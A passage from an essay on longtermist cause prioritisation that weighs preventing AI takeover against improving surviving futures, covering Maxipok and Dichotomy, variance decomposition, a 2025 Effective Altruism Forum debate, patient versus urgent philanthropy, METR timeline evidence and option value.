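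This limit would have to fall in a fairly narrow range. Most successes won't come near the limit if it is too high, and if it is too low, the world may already be so close to it that surviving would add little. People who accept a limit might also have to act much as if there were none. If the universe already contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a small range.

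Suffering raises a bigger problem, because its badness does not seem to have a similar limit. Ten times as many people in agony seems roughly ten times as bad. Bad futures could then vary enormously in value instead of clustering near zero. MacAskill and Assadi point out that there are about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so if one solar system's utopia is close to the limit, the worst possible future could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation, which would not support Maxipok.

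The last defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be at least a thousand times as valuable as almost any other likely use. If so, a future that produced something else would be almost worthless by comparison, however pleasant it was. MacAskill and Assadi, who are agnostic about the idea, call whatever the best use produces "valorium". There is some evidence that experiences vary this much. Dostoevsky wrote that he would give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

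If the best use of resources is that much better, far more futures count as catastrophes. A civilisation that kept control of its AI systems and filled space with ordinary happy lives would achieve less than a thousandth of what was possible. Someone who followed Maxipok would have to care a great deal about what people did after a successful transition. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Tremlett's announcement, thought the best use of resources was "wildly better" than what anyone would get without really aiming for goodness. He concluded that a key question was how to make the best use more likely if AI does not cause a disaster.

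### Intermediate futures

MacAskill and Assadi also raise two objections that apply to every defence of Dichotomy. One is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If 30 per cent of star systems went to groups that produced valorium and the rest to groups that produced almost nothing of value, the future would be about 30 per cent as good as it could be. The share could be anything from zero to 100 per cent and might depend on who held power when settlement began.

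A commenter replied that dividing space among vast numbers of groups would make futures more alike, because good and bad territories would average out. This is true if the groups are independent. Suppose each has an even chance of using its territory well. With four groups, the standard deviation of the share of territory used well is 25 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is half a point. People could still change the average. Raising each group's chance from 50 to 51 per cent would raise the expected share by one point, however many groups there were. But groups that inherited their values from the same transition would not be independent.

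The other objection is based on uncertainty. Someone who thinks Dichotomy might be true, but also gives some probability to a smooth range of outcomes, should on balance expect a range. The exception is if the best futures would be far better on the theories that support Dichotomy, because those theories might then outweigh the rest. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. A theory on which the best use of resources is 100,000 times better than other uses would outweigh one on which it is 1,000 times better, unless the more extreme theory was at least 100 times less likely. A theory on which it is ten billion times better could then outweigh that one in the same way.

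A weaker version of Dichotomy may be more plausible. The commenter who defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb proposed that most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would have been without any lock-in. Each of these would be an existential catastrophe. The proposal allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. The world government would be another, since it would make the future only 5 per cent worse.

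This might be enough to justify Maxipok for most purposes, but it changes what the rule recommends. If a badly designed constitution could reduce the future's value by 90 per cent, adopting it would count as an existential catastrophe. People could cause that catastrophe even with AI systems that did exactly what they wanted, so preventing takeover would be only part of the task.

Dichotomy also fits badly with the rest of the asymmetry argument. According to Step 2, people will still face major decisions after a successful transition. If all successes were about equally good, those decisions would matter much only if they risked another catastrophe. Someone could believe this of an open future that is still exposed to catastrophe, but not of a secure one in which people still have to choose between mediocre and excellent outcomes.

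Someone could also defend the asymmetry argument by accepting that successes vary greatly but denying that people today can lastingly affect which one happens. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this supports a narrower rule than Maxipok. If only the end of civilisation would have lasting effects, people should maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. An AI takeover would leave such a civilisation in place even if it killed every human, so the rule would give people no reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranked as the highest priority.

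A defender could answer that this is a matter of degree. Suppose a human-led future would be worth 0.5 and an AI-led future would be worth 0, while two possible human constitutions would lead to futures worth 0.5 and 0.55. Even if nine-tenths of each difference faded, choosing humans over AI would still matter ten times as much as choosing the better constitution. This is a more reasonable basis for step 3 than a general claim that nothing lasts. But it depends on human-led futures being fairly similar in value, which MacAskill and Moorhouse deny.

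### How much of the future will this century settle?

Variance measures how widely the possible values of the future spread around their average. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill estimates that this variance will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or takeover. If he is right, about two-thirds of it would remain to be settled in later centuries.

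The law of total variance shows what such an estimate implies. If *V* is the value of the future and *T* is the result of the transition, then

Var(*V*) = Var(E[*V* | *T*]) + E[Var(*V* | *T*)].

Var(E[*V* | *T*]) is the part of the variance that the transition settles. It is large if the average value of the future depends heavily on how the transition goes. E[Var(*V* | *T*)] is the average variance that remains after the transition.

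To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a takeover, which fixes the value of the future at zero, and an 80 per cent chance of a success, which leaves the value open with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The overall mean is 0.4. The transition settles 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04 of the variance and leaves 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072, so it settles about 36 per cent of the total of 0.112. All of this comes from the risk of takeover. A takeover would leave no variance, whereas a success would reduce it by only about a fifth, from 0.112 to 0.09.

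Now suppose that the transition also settles half of the variance within success, perhaps because people adopt a permanent constitution soon afterwards. That moves another 0.036 from the open part to the settled part. The transition then settles about 68 per cent of the total, and nearly half of that comes from choices within success. The table also includes a case in which an AI civilisation would be half as good as the average human-led one.

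| Value of the future after a takeover | Share of its own variance that success settles | Share of all variance that the transition settles | Part of this that comes from choices within success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 36% | None |
| 0 | Half | 68% | 47% |
| 0.25 | A quarter | 34% | 64% |

The last row comes close to MacAskill's estimate. His estimate is hard to accept for someone who thinks a takeover is fairly likely and would leave a worthless future. At a 20 per cent risk, whether a takeover happens accounts for more than a third of the variance in the first row. Successes could vary more than that row assumes and still average 0.5, but even if half were worth 0 and half were worth 1, takeover would account for a sixth of the total variance. That is half of the third MacAskill estimates, so other events could not account for most of it. His estimate is easier to accept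 if takeover is unlikely, or if AI-led futures would keep a good deal of value.

Even if he is right about the variance, it does not follow that people should spend most of their effort on choices within success. Variance measures how much depends on an event, but not how much anyone can improve the outcome. A fair coin toss could settle the whole future without giving anyone a way to influence the result. An action that made every possible future better by 0.1 would be very valuable but would leave the variance unchanged.

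Variance is also a poor guide to the value of prevention. In the first row, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.005 to expected value, whether the risk falls from 20 to 19 per cent or from 1 per cent to zero. But a 20 per cent risk contributes about 16 times as much variance as a 1 per cent risk. Variance also understates the importance of modest differences in value, because it squares them. If an AI civilisation would be worth 0.25 instead of zero, cutting the risk by one point adds half as much expected value, but the risk of takeover contributes only a quarter as much variance.

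MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. In the first row, this is 0.0004, the same as the gain from cutting the risk of takeover by 0.08 percentage points. Many decisions after a successful transition could pass such a low threshold. But a decision can pass even if nobody today knows how to improve it, so the test only identifies where to look for useful work.

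### What longtermists disagree about

Many people who favour prevention accept that improving successful futures could matter more, but doubt that anyone knows how to do it. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a debate week on this question from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether it was better "on the margin" to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive, and were meant to consider where the next talented person or donor would do the most good. *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) collects the reasons they gave.

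The votes are hard to interpret because two people who both wanted to prevent an AI takeover could vote on opposite sides. The organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life from Earth, so preventing a takeover mostly counted as improving the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted against the statement for this reason, although he thought that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention. Another user, William Kiely, ignored the definition and fairly strongly agreed with the statement.

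Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the announcement, distinguished AI takeover from extinction. He guessed that a takeover would have a one in three chance of killing basically all humans within 100 years. But he ranked takeover as worse for the long-term future than the destruction of all life on Earth, because if that happened, aliens might settle this region of space, and they would probably share more of his values than the AI systems would.

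Buck, a participant, thought that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Nick Laing asked for examples of work from 20 years ago that was aimed specifically at the future and was still useful. Tremlett was also uneasy about choosing a future for other people, since futures that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad now. None of this shows that good outcomes can't last. If anything, Tremlett's worry is more serious when outcomes can last, because people might make their mistakes permanent.

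Robi Rahman's version of the asymmetry argument depends on timing. New technologies may be most likely to cause extinction soon after people invent them, so people should concentrate on survival now and improve the future later. But he also raised a serious objection. Artificial superintelligence is the technology most likely to cause extinction, and people may also settle which values will guide the future when it arrives. If so, there might be no safe period afterwards in which to improve the future.

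On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that most people already have reasons to worry about extinction, but few are working out how to reach a worthwhile future. OllieBase pointed out that almost every political movement is trying to steer humanity in a better direction. Shiller replied that those movements mostly assume the world will go on working much as it has for the past 50 years. Ozzie Gooen noted that if utilitarians captured 5 per cent more of the universe, everyone else would have 5 per cent less, and feared that other communities would start thinking the same way. Preventing extinction causes much less of this conflict.

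Some people doubted that the question was useful. A forum user called jackva argued that few projects predictably help with only one of the two aims, and that debating them in public could make longtermists seem out of touch. Many projects do serve both aims, but people still have to choose between the aims when they conflict, as in the case of the world government.

Hutchinson returned to the question in May 2026, after noticing that many longtermists had shifted their focus from extinction and AI takeover towards the risk that a few humans would use AI to seize extreme power. This puzzled her because her intuition was that extinction lasts and most other effects fade. She could see some good reasons for the shift. AI systems had turned out to understand human intentions better than many people expected. AI had also advanced gradually enough for some people to see the value of controlling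 it and make plans. And the US federal government seemed to respect the separation of powers less.

She suspected that people had also changed their minds for reasons that didn't justify the change. For example, turmoil on OpenAI's board had made the danger of ambitious people more vivid, and longtermists shared their worry about concentration of power with a larger coalition. But she also thought she had been wrong to round the chance of locking in values down to nothing while treating preventing extinction as certain to have permanent effects. She ended up giving more priority than before to risks that don't involve extinction, though she was nervous that she was partly following the crowd.

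Step 3 could still hold if the main concern shifts from AI takeover to human dictatorship, because both concerns are about what people could lose. But the shift challenges the idea that solving alignment removes most of the danger, since a dictator could use AI systems that worked perfectly. Whether preventing a dictatorship counts as existential or trajectory impact depends on how bad the dictatorship would be, but the classification doesn't change how much good the prevention does.

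Vasco Grilo's comment on Hutchinson's post may better support step 3. He argued that people can bring about a permanent outcome and still make only a temporary difference. Suppose the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens is permanent. If it would have passed a few years later anyway, the campaigners who sped it up added only those few years of benefit. Grilo estimated that such efforts bring the change forward by about 3 to 10 years.

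People today have a special responsibility to prevent irreversible losses, even if good outcomes can also be permanent. If they fail to pass a good law, others can pass it later, but nobody can go back and prevent a takeover. This difference holds only while later people can still make the improvement. If a constitution or a division of the stars becomes permanent first, the failure to improve it is irreversible too.

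MacAskill based his reply to Hutchinson on two estimates. He put the chance that an event by 2100 will change the long-term value of civilisation at over 50 per cent, and the chance that one will keep Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars at under 1 per cent. He accepted that the first figure would fall if it covered only effects that people could predict to be good or bad, but not by enough to change his view. The comparison counts against giving extinction a special status. It is less relevant to step 3, because an AI takeover would itself affect long-term value, and MacAskill did not say how much of the 50 per cent would remain without AI takeover.

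He also reported a survey from a February 2026 meeting on existential security. Respondents ranked nine areas as priorities for a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. The effect of AI on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth. Space governance came last, even though MacAskill and Assadi consider the division of star systems one of the two most plausible ways for the future to become locked in.

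MacAskill warned that only 16 people answered and that they were probably not typical of the meeting. Their ranking also does not show which outcomes they thought had the most at stake. An area can rank first because few people work on it, and MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of human power. Someone could therefore think that takeover threatened the greater loss and still send the next capable person to work on something else.

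## Does the asymmetry favour acting now or saving for later?

Someone who wants to spend money on preventing an AI takeover has to decide when to spend it. Urgent longtermists think people who care about the long-run future should spend most of their resources on it soon. Patient longtermists would mostly invest money, build knowledge or recruit supporters, so that others can do more later. Both sides can use the asymmetry between bad and good outcomes to support their view.

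Money that arrives after a permanent catastrophe can't repair it. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) argues that donors in general have less reason to hurry if AI will cut the cost of fixing a problem from $10 billion today to $5 billion in ten years, as long as the problem will still be fixable then. This makes it more important to work out which problems are irreversible, as a completed takeover probably would be.

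But a successful transition would leave pivotal decisions for later, such as how to design a world constitution or divide up the stars. A fund that still existed when governments were making those decisions could pay for research and campaigning. The asymmetry alone doesn't determine which argument is stronger, because that also depends on how much savings would grow, whether they would survive, and how much good they could do later.

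### How much savings could grow

MacAskill's case for saving begins with compound interest. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 growing to $17 million at the same rate over the same period. If civilisation could last for billions of years, waiting two centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future the money might influence.

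Most of that growth might not give the fund any extra influence, since everyone else would be getting richer too. MacAskill therefore also considers the fund's share of the world economy. If the rate of return is one percentage point above the rate of economic growth, that share becomes about seven times as large in 200 years. This increase is much smaller, but it is a better guide to how much influence the fund would have when competing with other interests.

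Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, has built a model of when philanthropists should spend. In its basic version, as MacAskill describes it, the good that a donor can expect to do at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and how good the opportunities are at that time. One way to write this is

good done at time *t* = *I<sub>t</sub>* × *c*<sup>1−*η*</sup> / (1 − *η*),

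where *c* is the amount spent and *η* controls how quickly returns diminish. If *η* is one half, a donor has to spend four times as much to do twice as much good. *I<sub>t</sub>* is the influentialness of that time. A large fund facing steeply diminishing returns should spread its spending over many years, even if some years are much more influential than others.

### A rule for a small donor

Diminishing returns matter less to a small donor, because one small grant hardly changes the value of the next. Such a donor can use a simpler rule and spend now if

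*I*<sub>now</sub> > *S* × *R* × *I*<sub>later</sub>.

Here *S* is the chance that the money survives, stays usable by people who share the donor's aims, and reaches a future that is still open. *R* is the factor by which the money's share of the world's resources grows. Influentialness in this rule means the expected good from spending a given share of the world's resources, so general economic growth doesn't count as a gain.

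If *S* is 0.5 and *R* is 7, saving multiplies the donor's expected share by 3.5. Spending now is then better only if later influentialness will be less than 1/3.5, or about 29 per cent, of today's. The table shows how this threshold changes with *S* and with how long the money grows, assuming its share rises by about 1 per cent a year. Saving is better if later influentialness, as a multiple of today's, is above the figure shown.

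| Years of saving | Growth in share (*R*) | *S* = 0.9 | *S* = 0.5 | *S* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 7 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1.4 |

*S* is unlikely to stay constant over longer periods. Governments can seize a fund, wars can destroy it, and its managers can come to want something else. A fund with a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year would have only about a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, which would roughly cancel the sevenfold growth in its share. A patient fund therefore has to keep its annual risk of failure below the rate at which its share grows. That may be possible in ordinary times, but an AI transition could concentrate a large risk in a few years.

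This is why the date of the transition matters. If it were 150 years away, a patient donor could invest for 140 years, roughly quadruple their share, and still have ten years to spend the money on prevention. If it is ten years away, their share will grow by only about 10 per cent before then, and anyone who saves for longer is betting that the transition will go well without their help.

Early prevention can also be a good investment for people who care only about later hinges. Suppose patient donors together have a fund with a 50 per cent chance of reaching an open future. If they spend a tenth of it on prevention and raise that chance to 60 per cent, the expected amount that reaches that future rises from 50 to 54 per cent of the original fund, ignoring growth. The spending increases the expected amount as long as it raises the chance above about 55.6 per cent. No small fund could change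 the odds that much alone, and each donor would prefer the others to pay. But the calculation counts only the benefit to the fund's own savings, and preventing a takeover would also benefit everyone else.

### What if AI makes savings grow much faster?

A return of 5 per cent may be far too low an estimate for someone who expects rapid progress in AI. According to *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought's notes on a 2026 conversation between MacAskill and Tom Davidson, a colleague who studies how fast AI might improve, a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously might plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times their money, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. They also discussed the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, because AI workers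 could then do research that no charity could hire enough people to do today.

If *R* is 10 and *S* is 0.5, the later period needs to be only a fifth as influential as the present for saving to be better. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published that August by Manifund, which funds charitable projects, objects that many future donors already own shares in AI companies. In its example, a donor's $1 billion is half of this year's philanthropic funding. By the time that money has grown tenfold, other donors' wealth will have too, and the $10 billion might be only 1 per cent of a trillion dollars of annual giving. The donor's share would fall from 50 to 1 per cent, so *R* would be 0.02 instead of 10. With *S* at 0.5, the later period would have to be 100 times as influential as the present for saving to match giving now.

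These two values of *R* differ because they measure shares of different things. The donor's share of philanthropy matters if other donors would pay for the same projects, because the best ones would then already have money. The donor's share of the world economy is a better measure if the new donors would fund other things, or if the money has to compete with companies and governments. Manifund's example is a warning for people trying to prevent an AI takeover, since many of the future donors in it made their money at AI companies and may well care about the same risk.

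### Are later people likely to have more influence?

The rule also requires an estimate of how influential later times will be. MacAskill's 2020 paper gives two reasons to doubt that ours is the most influential time. One is a base-rate argument, which starts from the principle that people should initially reason as if they were a random member of their population. By this principle, someone who knows only that they live in Scotland should put their chance of being among its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

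If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the initial chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising it to about one in ten would take evidence roughly ten million times as likely if we are among that million as if we are not. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance provides a factor of about three. The arguments that we are this influential are informal and concern events that haven't happened.

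He thinks people who believe they live at the hinge are more likely to be mistaken than right. Events around us are easier to notice than events in the distant future, and anyone who wants more action on extinction risk has a motive to believe the danger is unusually high. In ancient China, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

The other argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew almost nothing about the risks to humanity's survival, and held moral views that most of us now find appalling. We would prefer that this person had passed their money on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had developed the idea of nuclear winter, and people could do little about misaligned AI. If knowledge and opportunities keep improving, later people should be able to use money better than we can.

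In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) rejects both arguments. MacAskill's version of the hinge claim assumes that civilisation will one day spread to the stars. If we knew that his version was true, we would know that humanity would survive, and reducing the risk of extinction would not be urgent. Parfit meant almost the opposite, that our time is a hinge because survival is in doubt.

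Allowing for that doubt changes the calculation. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/*N* for any known *N*. When *N* is uncertain, the chance is the average of 1/*N*. Dividing 1 by the average of *N* instead can give a far lower estimate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

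This greatly weakens the base-rate argument, but one in 77,000 is still a small chance. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence more than 8,000 times as likely if the hinge claim is true as if it is false. The new figure also comes almost entirely from worlds in which we are the last people. Being among the most influential of those who remain in such a world doesn't show that we could have prevented the disaster, so a donor needs evidence that the danger is real and that money can reduce it.

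Mogensen objects that the inductive argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but if investment means any use of money that aims at distant benefits, nearly everything longtermists do is investment, including research to prevent a takeover. MacAskill also seems to compare the value of direct spending in different centuries, but a donor has to compare spending today with investing today. If the two had always been equally valuable, and both had become more valuable over time, the historical trend would be real but would give no reason to save.

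The argument for saving is more convincing about future knowledge than about future opportunities. People in 2100 will probably understand AI much better than we do, but if the transition is over by then, it will be too late to use that knowledge to prevent a takeover.

### What later hinges change

MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual. All of civilisation is still on one planet, so a given sum of money is a relatively large share of total wealth. Economic growth is also too fast to last. Even at 2 per cent a year, after 10,000 years the economy would have to produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He thought these facts made it plausible that the most influential people would live within the next few thousand years, but not that they were more likely to live in our own lifetimes than in the next few centuries.

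Later hinges therefore count against the claim that this is the most influential time ever. They do much less to show that people should wait, because someone has to get civilisation through the present hinge before anyone can use a later one. Suppose the future has an expected value of *W* if humanity gets through the AI transition. A unit of money spent now raises the chance of getting through by *p*. The same share of the world's resources, spent at a later hinge, would increase the value of the future by a fraction *q*. Spending now is worth *pW*, and saving is worth *S* × *R* × *qW*. Since *W* is on both sides, spending now is better if

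*p* > *S* × *R* × *q*.

The total value at stake later cancels out, because if the later hinge matters more, reaching it matters more in the same proportion. Any continuing risk of catastrophe that lowers *W* also affects both sides equally. The choice between acting now and saving therefore depends on how far money can move each outcome.

Suppose a donor could raise the chance of getting through by one in a million today, or improve the future by one part in two million with the same share later. If *S* is 0.5 and *R* is 7, saving is worth 0.5 × 7 × 0.5 = 1.75 times as much as spending now. If the money has only ten years to grow, *R* is about 1.1 and saving is worth only 0.275 times as much, so spending now is almost four times as good. Saving could still be justified if money were unusually effective at a later turning point, but it isn't enough that people will face momentous decisions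 later.

A commenter on *Contra MacAskill* suggested that MacAskill favours saving partly because he thinks surviving futures vary widely in value. If money could do more to steer the future once an intelligence explosion had begun, *q* would be high compared with *p*. Someone who thought most human-led futures were about equally good would gain less by waiting.

### How soon might the transition come?

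MacAskill has since changed his mind about how special the present is. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2025, he described his earlier scepticism as an "outside view", which starts from the fact that we could have lived at any time and assumes that long-run trends will continue. The alternative is to look at the mechanisms that produce those trends. He had informally compared the two approaches for several years, and thought that people who reasoned about mechanisms had made better predictions about COVID-19, solar power and AI.

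He also argued that investment in AI was growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which could happen only once. He therefore expected unusually large progress towards AGI in the next five to ten years. The evidence for his new view is better than what he had in 2020, but he compared the two approaches only informally, and he noted that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, did not share many of his views.

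Evidence from 2026 makes an early transition look more likely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The tests measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon had doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially in the updated ones. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would become eight times as long in a year.

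METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration probably due to AI. He thought a simple extrapolation put fully automated AI improvement less than a year away. But outsiders can't examine much of the basis for METR's finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

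Faster progress may not lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shifted strongly towards expecting shorter timelines but only moderately towards expecting an explosion, because a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. Models also do worse at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR staff found that none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

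Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every four months, a constant gap of that size would delay each level of ability by only 20 or 21 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, which would mean a longer delay.

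The rate of doubling is also more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only a little over one doubling, or about five months of progress. The bigger uncertainty is whether progress on longer tasks of this kind will lead to AI systems that can do open-ended research and run institutions.

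People close to the work also think the danger is serious. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported his estimate and a statement by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment.

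On its own, a 10 per cent risk of extinction would reduce *S* only to 0.9, which is little reason to stop saving. Takeovers that leave people alive, dictatorships and early lock-in would lower it further. But *p* provides the stronger case for spending. If even a leading company has no plan, as Hubinger says of Anthropic, good research might be unusually valuable, provided someone knows which research to fund.

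Money is not necessarily more effective when the transition is nearer. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* warns that people who think it is overlook major considerations on the other side. For example, a research programme that takes five years is of little use if the transition arrives in three. Short timelines favour spending on work that can finish in time, and they strengthen the case against waiting for better opportunities.

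### What option value supports

Economists have a well-known argument for waiting when a decision is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made it in 1974 using the example of developing a natural area, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. If people will learn more about the value of something they might destroy, it can be worth preserving it to keep the choice open, even when present evidence favours destroying it.

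Suppose a government can build a dam in a valley now or decide next year. The dam is worth 60, plus an extra 5 if it is built now. By next year, the government will know whether the untouched valley is worth 100 or nothing, which are equally likely. Building now is worth 65, which is better than committing now to preserve the valley, worth 50 on average. But a government that waits can keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, so waiting is worth (100 + 60)/2 = 80 on average.

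The option is worth 20, the difference between 80 and the 60 the government could expect next year if it had to decide without learning anything. If it were never going to learn more, it would lose 5 by waiting.

This argument favours delaying irreversible acts, such as launching a superintelligence that nobody can shut down, but not delaying prevention, because prevention keeps the choice open. If funders put off safety research until they know more, others may take an irreversible step in the meantime.

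Spending money is irreversible too, so donors gain something by learning first. MacAskill gives an example in which we have a 60 per cent chance of using some money well, while a later person would have an 80 per cent chance. If using it well is worth 1 and using it badly is worth 0, passing it on raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. But a one in four chance that the later person will be too late cancels this gain, since 0.75 × 0.8 is 0.6, and any higher chance makes spending now better. Better knowledge is therefore a good reason to save for a later pivotal period, or to wait a few months before this one, but a poor reason to miss this one altogether.

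Delaying superintelligence also has downsides. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He deliberately considers only people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for them and that the best strategy under many assumptions is to move quickly. For longtermists, a delay of a few years loses very little of the future, and the case for it depends mostly on whether people would use the time to make the launch safer.

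### Dividing money between now and later

Few donors have to choose between spending everything and saving everything. For a large fund, diminishing returns usually make a mixture better. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula for the best fraction of a fund to spend each year, assuming that influentialness stays constant:

(*rη* − *r* + *δ*) / *η*.

Here *r* is the rate of return, *η* again controls how quickly returns diminish, and *δ* is the discount rate. MacAskill notes that in Trammell's model *δ* should include the annual risk of extinction or lock-in. A 10 per cent risk over a decade is about 1 per cent a year. If this risk were the only reason to discount, a fund would spend 1 per cent a year with *η* equal to 1, or 3 per cent with *η* equal to 2 and a 5 per cent return.

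These rates seem low for someone who fears a takeover within ten years. They are low because the formula assumes that the fund can't affect the danger. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a model in which the money pays for research to prevent unfriendly AI and any money left is used to do good afterwards. In that model, the best plan is to invest everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then spend about 3 per cent a year once its median expected date is within a few decades.

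The dispute over the intelligence explosion involves much faster spending. Manifund reports that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might spend 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30 to 50 per cent instead. These figures come to about 1.5 per cent a year for MacAskill and 9 to 15 per cent for Manifund if the spending is spread evenly from August 2026. Both would direct a lot of money at the transition, so they mostly disagree about whether to spend before or during the present hinge. Saving for later hinges would be a much longer-term bet.

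Some opportunities won't last even until the explosion. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that some of what donors can fund in 2026 will no longer be available in 2028, because politicians are still forming their views on AI and young people are still choosing careers. Manifund adds that organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and that donors need practice before they can give away huge sums well. According to Forethought, MacAskill himself thinks the case for waiting might fail if good philanthropy depends on a sequence of real-world lessons that AI can't speed up.

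He and Manifund come closest to agreeing on money spent now to make later spending more effective. A donor could pay today to train researchers, test grant-making methods and build organisations that could use ten times as much money in three years. This work does some good if the transition comes early and prepares for larger spending if the transition comes late. It also shows why Mogensen found it so hard to distinguish spending from investing.

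The best mix of spending and saving for a community may not be the best one for each donor. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that when patient and impatient funders support the same cause, in the simplest cases the patient ones spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later. A patient donor could reasonably leave prevention to impatient donors if they were already funding it well. But if the impatient donors had left valuable work unfunded, a patient donor who saved would leave it unfunded when that was most dangerous.

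Beliefs about the long run therefore don't determine when a particular donor should give. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent longtermists spend rather than save at current margins, though it is slightly more favourable to saving for the urgent ones. An urgent longtermist might keep money for a crisis in 2028, while a patient one might spend it now on institutions meant to last for centuries. Small donors have less reason to save than large ones, because they can give everything to this year's best underfunded project without using up the good opportunities. A billionaire who tried this might run out of good projects to fund.

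## Should a good outcome be kept open or made secure?

People who came through the AI transition safely would have a lot to protect and a lot still to decide. If they left everything open, a later war, weapon or dictator could destroy what they had, but protecting it with permanent institutions might make their own mistakes permanent too.

In his 2013 paper on existential risk prevention, Bostrom uses the term "subsequent ruination" for cases where humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then loses them forever. This is one of his four classes of existential catastrophe. The others are human extinction, permanent stagnation and "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that leaves the future irreparably bad.

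Bostrom saw no practical reason to worry about this yet, arguing that people today can influence events after technological maturity only by helping humanity get there in good condition. He also thought the risk might be low by then, because people would live on many planets, few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could foresee threats. But just after a successful AI transition, humanity might have such advisers while still living on one planet. Many of the most dangerous technologies might also be about to arrive.

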